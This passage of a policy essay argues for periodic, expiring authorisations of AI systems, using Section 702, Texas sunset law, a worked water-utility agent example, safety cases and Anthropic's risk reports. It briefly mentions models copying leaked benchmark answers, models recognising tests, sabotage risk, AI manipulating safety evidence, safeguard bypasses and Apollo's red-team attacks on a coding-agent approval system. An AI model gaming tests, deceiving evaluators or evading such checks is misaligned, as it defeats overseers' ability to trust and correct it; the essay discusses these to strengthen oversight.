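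A deadline gives leverage to anyone whose vote is needed, and some of the bargaining over Section 702 had little to do with surveillance. *FISA* (Grayer, 2026) reports that conservative Republicans withheld their votes in April until the Speaker attached an unrelated measure, and the bill that passed the House also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* reports that Democrats opposed an extension in June because President Trump had picked Bill Pulte, a housing official, as temporary director of national intelligence.

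The lapse has also stopped very little surveillance. A special court certifies the programme for up to a year at a time, and the law lets collection continue until the current certification runs out on 17 March 2027, about nine months after the law expired. Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee had warned before the deadline of severe, even fatal, consequences. Telephone companies had said they might stop cooperating. But in November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected.

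This safety net probably made it easier for Congress to let the law expire, because nobody would have to answer for a sudden loss of intelligence. It also removed most of the pressure on the agencies to accept reforms. The pressure may return in March. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, has warned officials that a renewal early in 2027 would look very different. Some senators would rather renew the law before then by attaching it to a larger bill, which more than two dozen advocacy groups oppose, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*.

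Lauenroth credits the deadlines with forcing officials to explain in public how they use the power. The deadlines have also produced a lot of debate. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* accuses the administration of withholding a critical court ruling while telling Congress that FBI searches were over 99% compliant. If that is right, even a real deadline has not given Congress the evidence it needs.

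### A French trial and Texan agencies

France's 2023 law for the Paris Olympics let the authorities test software that scans camera footage for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags. The law set an end date for the trial and required an official evaluation. The evaluators found mixed results, with the software much better at some tasks than others, but the government still sought to prolong the trial. Supporters of a trial can treat disappointing results as a reason to keep testing unless somebody has stated beforehand which results would end it.

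Texas has been more willing to let agencies end. Under its Sunset Act of 1977, most state agencies cease to exist on a set date, typically twelve years after their last review, unless the legislature passes a law to continue them. A commission made up mostly of legislators first examines whether the state still needs the agency, and the commission's staff publish recommendations. The legislature has abolished some agencies and moved the work of others elsewhere. An agency that is not continued generally gets up to a year to wind up its affairs.

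Unlike a president, who can renew an emergency, a Texas agency cannot renew itself, and another agency can often take over its remaining work. The threat of expiry is weaker where the state has no substitute. In 2017, the legislature's regular session ended without a law to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, and the governor called a special session to save it. Expiry would be a similarly weak threat for an AI system that nobody can replace.

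### What it costs to stop a widely used model

In June 2026, a government order led to a 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and customers lost access as they would if an authorization lapsed. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for everyone. The government was reacting to reports that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same things.

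Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, cites British lawmakers who noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Maldonado expects careful buyers to respond by splitting work between vendors, building in redundancy and hesitating to use the most capable American models in critical operations. Neither account quantifies the damage. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Stopping a model that a hospital had used for two years to schedule its operating theatres would do much more harm.

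The government had options short of a complete halt. Maldonado suggests telling the company about the weakness, giving it a set time to fix it, and meanwhile restricting only the dangerous behaviour or limiting who can use the model. Mythos 5 came back in roughly this way, for about 100 vetted American institutions. But the government and the company settled the matter in private letters, and there is no published standard showing what satisfied the government, so another company in the same position would not know how to get its model back.

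The Atlantic Council's article proposes that emergency orders against a model should expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. If the government does nothing, the model runs again, whereas under periodic reauthorisation it would stop. The two could coexist, provided that the end of an emergency order does not revive an authorisation that lapsed while the order was in force.

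Users can also get a withdrawn AI system restored without help from government. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they were attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The removal was a product decision, not a safety refusal, and OpenAI already had a newer model to replace GPT-4o. A board that refuses to renew a popular system should expect at least as much pressure.

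### Making refusal affordable

The effect of dependence on a renewal decision can be put in a simple formula. Let p be the chance, on the evidence, that the system has a serious fault, H the harm that a faulty system would do during the next period, and C the cost of managing without the system for that period, including any harm to people. Refusal is worthwhile when

pH > C, or equivalently p > C/H

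Suppose a serious fault in the hypothetical water-utility agent would cost $1 million over a quarter, and running without the agent would cost $400,000 in overtime and late repairs. The board should refuse reauthorization only if it thinks a fault is at least 40% likely. If the utility prepares well enough to cut the cost of stopping to $50,000, a 5% chance is enough to justify refusing. Preparation therefore lets the board act on a much weaker warning.

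The most important preparation is therefore a fallback, a way to do at least part of the system's work once it has stopped. The utility should rehearse the fallback with the agent switched off, before the first authorisation and again in every period. A written plan is not enough, because people lose the skills that the system has taken over and phone numbers go out of date. Rehearsals cost money and will delay some repairs, but they give the board a measured value for C in place of the operations manager's guess.

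The authorisation has to lapse without anyone ordering it. The expiry timer should run on a service that neither the vendor nor the operations department can pause or reset, and a late signature should start a new application rather than revive the old authorisation. The utility also needs a list of every permission that could keep the agent working, such as a vendor's maintenance login or a second key for testing. The Section 702 certification shows that a system stops only when its last permission expires.

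Cutting the agent's authority in stages makes the final stop less abrupt. It is safer to take whole areas of work away from the agent and give them to people than to have a person approve each of its actions, because the Claude Code testers described earlier approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Each stage needs its own end date, or the agent could spend months working with reduced authority and no valid renewal.

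Emergency extensions need a strict limit, because thirteen one-week extensions in a row add up to another quarter without a renewal decision. The utility could allow one extension of up to seven days in any twelve months, and only when the board has been unable to decide. An extension should never overturn a refusal.

An extension should also penalize the applicant. The agencies lost nothing from Section 702's extensions in April 2026, since collection continued in full. During an extension for the utility agent, the agent could have less authority and the vendor could receive no fee. The extra days could be deducted from the next period, so that the following expiry date stays the same. The burden should fall on the vendor and the operations department, not on households waiting for repairs. This could be unfair if the board caused the delay by failing to meet. In that case the vendor could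 keep its fee, but the agent should still lose authority, and the utility's directors should have to explain the missed meeting.

### A lapse plan for the water utility

In this invented plan, the agent serves four districts and its authorisation runs for 90 days. It expires at ten on a weekday morning, when dispatchers and crews are at work and can deal with problems.

| Day | The agent's authority | What people do |
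|---|---|---|
| 60 | Full | The operations manager submits the renewal file. Dispatchers update the crew rota, phone numbers, priority rules and list of the agent's permissions. |
| 67 | None for one eight-hour shift | Dispatchers run all four districts by hand and record every late or missed job. |
| 75 | Full | The board meets with the results of the rehearsal. If it renews, the agent carries on and the steps below don't apply. |
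| 78 | Three districts | Dispatchers take over the first district. The manager books overtime for the next three weeks. |
| 82 | One district | Dispatchers take over two more districts and compare the number of overdue urgent jobs with the previous month's. |
| 86 | Ranks jobs but sends no crews | Dispatchers take over the last district. They rank jobs themselves before looking at the agent's list. |
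| 89 | Ranks jobs but sends no crews | Staff export all open jobs and check them against customer calls and sensor alarms. This is the last day to request an extension. |
| 90, 10:00 | None | The heartbeats stop. Within about a minute the credentials expire, and staff try each one to confirm that it fails. |
| 91–97 | None, or ranking only under an extension | Dispatchers work from the exported list. The manager reports overdue urgent jobs to the board every day. |
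| 97, 10:00 | None | Any extension ends. The agent can return only through a new application. |

The board can still renew the agent's authority at any time before it ends on day 90, or on day 97 with an extension. The agent would then get its districts back one at a time, after dispatchers had entered the jobs they handled in the meantime. Without those entries, it would start with outdated information and might send crews to repairs they had already finished.

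The plan's weakness is that if the agent saves a lot of work, the dispatchers will be tired and behind schedule by the second week, and the pressure to bring it back will grow. The utility should decide in advance which work it will postpone, such as routine inspections, and how many extra dispatchers it can call on. If rehearsals show that these measures are not enough to keep up with urgent repairs, the utility depends on the agent more than a quarterly authorisation allows for. It should then reduce the agent's role while the agent is still running, for example by returning one district to people permanently.

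### When the stop itself is dangerous

Stopping an AI system can hurt people. A water main might burst at night, minutes after the agent loses access, with nobody assigned to send a crew. Heartbeats increase the risk because a network fault can cut off a healthy agent at any hour.

Much of this danger comes from surprise, which a planned lapse largely avoids. Anthropic's customers had almost no warning in June 2026, whereas the utility knows the expiry date three months ahead. When the agent loses access, it should be unable to issue new orders, but the orders it has already sent should stay valid so crews can finish their work. Pressure alarms and automatic pump shut-offs should never depend on the agent.

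A utility that still can't stop the agent safely is at risk even without an expiry date, because the vendor could go bankrupt, a cyberattack could take the agent offline, or the government could order it off at short notice. Renewal deadlines make the utility address its dependence on the agent at a time it has chosen. But they also give operators a reason to neglect the fallback, since they can then argue that refusing renewal would be too dangerous. The board should therefore treat a failed rehearsal of the fallback as a reason to cut the agent's authority, even when the agent itself has done nothing wrong.

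Some systems may have no adequate human fallback, perhaps because they react faster than people can. When authorization for one of these lapses, control could pass to simpler software that does less and follows fixed rules. An older version of the same model is a poor choice because it may share the fault that led to the refusal to renew. If no substitute can keep people safe, the threat of a full stop isn't credible, and presenting the expiry date as a safeguard would be misleading.

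A gradual reduction also leaves a faulty agent with some authority for 15 more days after the board meets, or up to 22 with an extension. That is reasonable when the board has merely failed to decide. If the board has found that the agent is sending crews into danger, it should skip the stages and cut off access at once. Dispatchers would then have minutes rather than weeks to take over, so at least one rehearsal a year should come without warning.

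## Putting the burden of proof on continuation

A utility with a rehearsed fallback can realistically refuse renewal, but its board still has to decide unclear cases. Strong evidence of either a fault or safety makes the decision easy. Many files will contain neither, so the board needs a rule, agreed before anyone sees the evidence, for whether to renew when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Three rules under one name

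"Burden of proof" can refer to who must produce the evidence, who loses if it is inconclusive, or how strong it must be. Lawyers call these the burden of production, the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must produce the evidence, loses if it is inconclusive, and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

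A renewal scheme can look strict even if it settles only who must produce the evidence. Suppose a water utility requires the vendor of its AI agent to submit a 300-page file, but lets the board refuse renewal only if it finds a serious fault. The board still has to prove the case for stopping the agent.

In the hypothetical file for the third renewal, the agent finished 96% of its jobs on time, but the number of urgent jobs in the fourth district fell by 30%. The vendor credits new pipes the utility laid there in the spring. One dispatcher suspects the agent no longer opens a job when an old sensor gives a faint reading. Customer calls might show who is right, but the utility changed its phone system during the quarter and lost five weeks of records.

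If those who want to stop the agent bear the burden of proof, the board renews its authorization because nobody has shown a fault. Putting the burden on continuation means the vendor has to show that the agent responds to serious leaks in all four districts. The vendor has shown this for only three, so the agent's authority in the fourth lapses. If the utility can't separate the districts, the whole authorization lapses.

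Putting the burden on continuation also means that the lost phone records hurt the vendor's case, so the vendor has a reason to pay for crews to inspect 60 randomly chosen sites in the district before the meeting. If 5% of sites had a serious leak that the agent had missed, the chance of finding none in 60 inspections would be 0.95^60, or about 5%. A clean result would be fairly good evidence for the vendor.

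How much the burden matters depends on the standard of proof. Let s be the chance, on the evidence, that the agent is safe enough, and θ the standard:

- With the burden on continuation, the board renews only if s > θ.
- With the burden on stopping, the board refuses only if 1 − s > θ.

If the standard of proof is 50%, the two rules lead to different decisions only when s is exactly 50%. If the standard is 95%, a board that places the burden on continuation renews only when s is above 95%, while a board that places it on refusal refuses only when s is below 5%. For any file with s between those thresholds, the first board refuses and the second renews.

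Refusal is worthwhile when the chance of a serious fault exceeds C/H, the cost of managing without the agent divided by the harm from a faulty one, which gives a standard of θ = 1 − C/H. For the utility, θ is 60% when stopping costs $400,000 and 95% when preparation has cut that cost to $50,000. A board that could estimate s precisely would need only this standard. In practice, one member may think s is 70% and another 97%, and if neither can show the other to be wrong, the burden of proof decides the outcome.

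### Affirmative safety and the safety case

*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that anyone who develops or deploys a high-risk AI system should have to show that it keeps certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. It would not be enough that nobody had found a danger. The technical evidence would cover how the model behaves, what happens inside it and how its developer trained it. The paper also calls for operational evidence, such as the developer's information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. Periodic reauthorization would require the developer or operator to show all this again each time permission runs out.

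The usual way to present such evidence is a safety case, a written, structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear and offshore oil companies have written them for decades. A short version for the invented agent might look like this:

| Part | Entry for the water-utility agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next 90 days, crews will reach serious leaks in all four districts at least as quickly as they would under manual dispatch. |
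| Argument | The agent receives a signal for every serious leak, ranks it as urgent and sends a crew. If any step fails, a dispatcher notices within an hour. |
| Evidence | Inspections of 60 random sites in each district, test alarms sent without warning, and response times from the last rehearsal without the agent. |
| Assumptions | Sensors report every 15 minutes, the model and its instructions stay the same, and two dispatchers are always on duty. |
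| The case is void if | The vendor changes the model, a district's sensors fail for more than a day, or a serious leak gets no crew within four hours. |

The argument deserves the closest reading, because a file can contain a lot of accurate evidence that doesn't support the claim. For instance, the 96% completion rate doesn't count any leaks that the agent ignored.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a real and much longer example. It assesses the risk of misalignment through eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of those models. A separate list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests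 more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, a reader can see that the claim based on tests is weaker and ask how well the other three support the main claim without it.

### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case describes a system at one time, and both the system and its surroundings can change before the next renewal. A case should therefore state which changes it covers. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage people's work. According to a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic argued that the assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Stating the scope in advance gives outsiders grounds to object when a developer applies an old assessment to a new model outside that scope.

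Shajari, whose proposal ties an agent's authority to current evidence, separates two ways for evidence to fail:

evidence e counts at time t only if Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X_t)

Here X_t is the state of the system and its surroundings. Suppose the utility tested its agent in March and installed new sensors in April. The March result can still be valid, since the test was sound and nobody has altered the record, but it may no longer apply. A change in the system can thus remove some of the evidence for a claim, which weakens the claim and reduces what the agent may do. Shajari's software traces these effects by mapping which claims depend on which evidence. It then re-examines only the affected claims, so a new sensor in one district need not require re-examining the whole case.

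The same rule applies to agents that learn on the job by rewriting their own instructions or adding to their memory. Such an agent keeps its name and credentials, but Shajari does not presume that it keeps its authority. Actions approved earlier can also lose their approval. If an order is queued when the agent's authority is reduced, the system rejects it and requires a new decision.

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a similar method in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (December 2024). Borrowing from the self-driving car industry, they link the claims in a safety case to measurements the developer keeps taking after release. When a measurement moves outside its expected range, the developer has to revisit the claim. They demonstrated the method on a template for a model's hacking abilities, not on a full case for a deployed model.

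These methods work only if somebody has written an assumption down and arranged to measure it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, and revised its view of an earlier period as a result. Anthropic had relied on the classifiers in assessing chemical and biological risks without noticing the gap. The utility could make the same mistake by writing that two dispatchers are always on duty and never checking the rota. The case should state who checks each assumption and how often.

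### How the burden drifts back

Even when a rule requires those who want to continue to justify it, reviewers can gradually come to expect proof from those who want to stop. Canadian law requires a tribunal to review immigration detention after 48 hours, again within the following seven days, and then at least every 30 days. In the 2004 case *Thanabalasingham*, the Federal Court of Appeal held that the government must always justify continued detention, but that it could make its initial case by relying on the reasons for earlier detention. The detainee would then have to present some evidence or risk staying in detention. Tribunal members also had to give clear and compelling reasons for departing from an earlier decision.

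There is a good argument for that last requirement, since a person's freedom should not depend on which member hears the case. But it makes release harder to justify than detention, and an early mistake becomes harder to correct each time a new decision repeats it. In *Chhina* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada observed that the reviews were prone in practice to rely on earlier reasoning instead of considering the case afresh. Later decisions that cite earlier ones may therefore add no new evidence.

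The same could happen at the water utility if the board can renew "for the reasons given last quarter". The board should have to give reasons for renewing and support each claim in the safety case with evidence gathered since the last decision. Members could write down a provisional view before reading the previous decision, as with the agent's own summary.

A safety case can itself start from the assumption that the system is safe. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 that should have identified the danger. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft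 was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and writing the case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but the Ministry of Defence still accepted the work. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger rather than confirm that there was none.

Thirty years without a particular accident is evidence, but how much it shows depends on how often the fault would have caused one. Suppose the utility's board starts with a 5% chance that the agent has a serious fault, and the agent then has four quiet quarters. If such a fault would cause a visible failure in 20% of quarters, the chance that the agent has one drops to

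0.05 × 0.8^4 / (0.05 × 0.8^4 + 0.95) ≈ 2.1%

If the fault would appear in only 1% of quarters, perhaps because it matters only in a severe freeze, the chance stays at about 4.8%. A vendor who relies on a quiet record should therefore have to explain which faults, if present, would have appeared in the past year. The record may be good evidence about everyday dispatching but almost no evidence about dispatching in a freeze.

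### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains the closest practice among frontier developers to a regularly renewed safety case. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It describes the company's position on a date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

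For each kind of catastrophe it considers, Anthropic must set out the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. In the same report, it must review any safeguards that changed since the previous report, and whether decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable. That last requirement guards against the Canadian problem, because Anthropic has to reconsider some of its earlier decisions in light of new information.

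Anthropic's own specialists write the report, and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Both have to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

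Outside review is required if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions properly. A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The Trust can also demand a review at any time. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so they may not deliver their verdict until after the chief executive has approved the report.

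The policy doesn't make stopping the default. Anthropic doesn't have to withdraw a model if a report is late or an outside reviewer rejects its reasoning. It does commit to delaying development and deployment in limited circumstances. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, and it has or will soon have a highly capable model, it will require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" before going ahead. This puts the burden of proof on continuation, but the commitment doesn't apply if competitors' progress is uncertain. Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

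In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that version 3.0 dropped this language in February 2026, along with a promise to write an "affirmative case" once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. They point out that the old commitment had an escape clause for when competitors did not take equivalent precautions, and they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They prefer a policy that the company will follow, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

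Another weakness of the dropped promise was that the burden began only when a model crossed a threshold, which moves the dispute to whether it has crossed. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for an affirmative case, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, which is a sensible response to uncertainty. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold two weeks later. Williams and Freund describe the incentive behind such disputes. A company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if crossing it triggers expensive safeguards or a pause.

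The new threshold has caused similar trouble. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article that cites Gizmodo, Anthropic warned investors in a 2 November filing that it might be approaching the threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. In the 10 November version, it treated the threshold as reached. The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, will need an outside review if reaching the threshold also makes Anthropic's models highly capable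 under the policy and Anthropic redacts the report heavily.

The water utility can avoid this kind of argument by requiring a full safety case at every renewal, however capable the agent is. Nobody can then escape the requirement by understating the agent's capabilities.

### A correct conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR's review of an earlier report shows why a board should judge the evidence submitted as well as the conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate. It criticised the small sample, framing and coarse questions of one part of that evidence, a survey about how people used the model. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion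 if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR's approach is reasonable for someone estimating the risk. But if a board that places the burden of proof on continuation does the same, it begins to make the vendor's case. The utility's board would do better to return the file on day 75 and give the vendor until day 90 to correct it. Evidence from outside the file can count, but somebody should add it to the safety case and explain which claim it supports.

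A better file may still leave the main question open. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to a large amount of private information. It then required METR to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. More disclosure would let outsiders check this evidence, but a board that could see it would still need a rule for inconclusive evidence.

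Anthropic recently put the burden of proof on going ahead, for one decision, by slowing down without waiting for evidence of danger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. But Anthropic chose the delay, judges for itself when to end it, and applied it to a model that nobody yet depends on. For AI development as a whole, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the burden on the case for stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, believes that safe AI is possible, and writes that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

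### When safety cannot be proved

Critics of affirmative safety can fairly object that nobody can prove an AI system safe. Testers can't try every situation, and a model may behave differently once it recognises a test. If renewal required certainty, every authorisation would lapse, and the public would lose useful systems along with dangerous ones. If the water utility lost its system, repairs could slow and more streets could flood.

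A safety case, however, does not have to show that a system will never cause harm. The utility's claim covers one use for 90 days and compares the agent with manual dispatch, which also makes mistakes. The required strength of evidence can then rise with the stakes. Using the same formula with invented costs, the utility could set different standards for different kinds of authority:

| What the agent may do | Harm from a serious fault, H | Cost of managing without it, C | Highest acceptable chance of a serious fault, C/H |
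|---|---|---|---|
| Rank jobs for dispatchers to check | $100,000 | $20,000 | 20% |
| Send crews | $1 million | $50,000 | 5% |
| Open and close large valves | $20 million | $50,000 | 0.25% |

No board can tell a 0.25% chance of a fault from a 1% chance by reading a file, so the utility should translate these figures into specific kinds of evidence. For ranking, it might be enough to compare the agent's list with the dispatchers' list. For sending crews, the utility might also require clean site inspections and a successful rehearsal of the fallback. For controlling valves, the vendor might have to show that separate equipment would prevent dangerous pressure whatever command the agent sent. That case would depend much less on predicting the agent's behaviour.

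Anthropic recommends a similar progression for the whole industry in its current policy. When it is merely plausible that a model could carry out catastrophic sabotage, a simple argument based on the model's limited abilities may be enough. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers should add monitoring, restrictions on the model and evidence that it does not tend to deceive people. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should also consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

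Stricter standards still have a price. Suppose that demanding more evidence raises the board's catch rate from 80% to 95%, but also makes it refuse a safe agent in 10% of quarters instead of 1%. With a 5% chance of a fault and stopping costs of $50,000, the average gain per quarter is

0.05 × 0.15 × ($1,000,000 − $50,000) − 0.95 × 0.09 × $50,000 = $2,850

If stopping costs $400,000, the same calculation gives a loss of $29,700, so the objection about losing useful systems is much stronger for a utility that has neglected its fallback.

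Competition creates a different difficulty. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the less careful companies will set the pace and the world may become less safe. This is a serious argument against one frontier developer taking on the full burden alone, and a reason for regulators to impose it on all of them. The argument is much weaker for the water utility, which would not lose customers to a rival if it dispatched crews by hand for three months.

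A vendor may still be unable to meet the standard for the authority it wants. The board can then renew a smaller authority for which the evidence is good enough, such as ranking jobs without sending crews. It should not lower the standard for the larger authority just because the vendor has done its best, since the difficulty of testing an agent's behaviour in a severe freeze does not make the agent safer in one.

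## Requiring fresh evaluations at each renewal

Old test results may no longer apply once an agent or its surroundings have changed, and several changes can happen in a single quarter. Suppose a water utility's AI agent passed all its tests in March. By June, the vendor has switched it to a newer language model and given it a tool for hiring outside contractors. The agent has also added 4,000 notes to its memory and started serving a new housing estate.

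The agent therefore needs a fresh evaluation, which tests the current system on material that neither the system nor its developer has seen. Even if nothing had changed, repeating the March tests would mostly confirm what the board already knew. If those tests never included a faint reading from an old sensor, the agent could pass them every quarter and still ignore such readings.

The utility's file for each renewal should contain an account of every change, new tests, a sample of logs from live operation, a list of incidents and near misses, and the results of the latest fallback rehearsal.

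### Whether it is still the same agent

Some of these changes can happen during a task. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent authorised to find out why a test failed. While working, it might save untrusted text as a permanent rule or pass the next stage to a second agent. The old permissions still apply, although the user never evaluated the changed agent.

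Zhang and Zhang propose fixing two limits when the user grants authority. The first is a list of the kinds of change that leave the authorisation in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's next action is harmless. The second is a ceiling on what the agent may do. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink at any time and can grow if the evidence meets conditions set in advance, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. The agent's record of success isn't enough to raise it, because the agent helps to produce that record. The utility's agent closes its own jobs, for example, so before letting it open valves, the board should want evidence from people who visited the sites.

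The paper sorts changes into six overlapping classes, which the utility could use as a checklist:

| What changed | Example at the water utility | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The vendor switches to a newer model. | Everything that depends on the agent's judgement |
| Tools and permissions | The agent can now hire contractors. | Spending limits, and whether it hires when the utility's own crews are free |
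| Delegation | A second agent now books the crews. | The two agents working together |
| Task | The agent moves from ranking jobs to sending crews. | Its dispatch decisions, even if the software is the same |
| Sources it trusts | Customer emails now feed into its memory. | Whether a false email can change its priorities |
| Safeguards | The vendor updates the software that blocks forbidden orders. | Whether each block still works |

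Voiding the authorisation after any change would be too strict, since the agent's memory changes with every job. Shajari separates changes that could affect an agent's authority from the smaller number that are found to affect it when checked. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often their rules would suspend an agent needlessly or let a harmful change through.

The board also needs a way to find undeclared changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard evidence record for banks' AI agents that identifies an agent by its model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials, operating environment and responsible owner at a stated time. The utility could save the same details every night and compare them with those from the last renewal. It should also freeze the model, instructions and tools from the first test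 until the board decides, and repeat the affected tests after any urgent fix made during that time.

Old evidence loses the most value when the model changes. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave logged inputs from an agent's earlier work to the original model and to a new one. The original model repeated its recorded actions in every episode, while the new model did so in none of the 99. The new model may have done equally well by taking different actions, but the logs could not show whether it had.

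*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compares two versions of an agent by first measuring how much the old version's behaviour varies between repeated runs. The new version passes only if it differs from the old one by no more than this variation on every trait measured. A separate model judges the agent's output and a program checks its decisions against known answers, because the agent's own assessment is not enough. For the utility, a pass would show that the new agent ranks jobs much as the old one did, so the new agent could pass and still ignore leaks if the old one ignored them.

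### When test questions leak

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. AI companies used it as a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one task drew on the project's release notes.

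Many of the problems were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 that one of its models had not consistently solved, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. A model's score therefore depended partly on how many of the problems it had already seen and how many of its correct solutions the tests rejected.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, which did not last long either. In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped it because some models had copied answers from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation.

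The utility's tests could leak in two ways. If the vendor sees the March scenarios, those scenarios may end up in the next model's training data, perhaps by accident. If a test replays a real burst main from last winter, the agent may find the answer in the utility's job archive. The tester should change the streets and times, block the agent's access to the archive and keep new scenarios away from the vendor until the board has decided. Dispatchers should also try each scenario first to find any where a sensible answer is marked wrong.

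Test results can also depend on the starting conditions. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an agent that took over another agent's unfinished work caused harm in 11.5% of live runs, compared with 17.8% when they tested it in a clean workspace. A test of the utility's agent should include the backlog, absent crews and half-finished jobs it would face on a normal day.

### A re-test on attacks the developer never saw

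Anthropic's auto mode, which approves or blocks a coding agent's actions, has had a fresh evaluation of this kind. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into real coding sessions to see what auto mode would miss. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with advice on fixing the weaknesses. Anthropic improved auto mode, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

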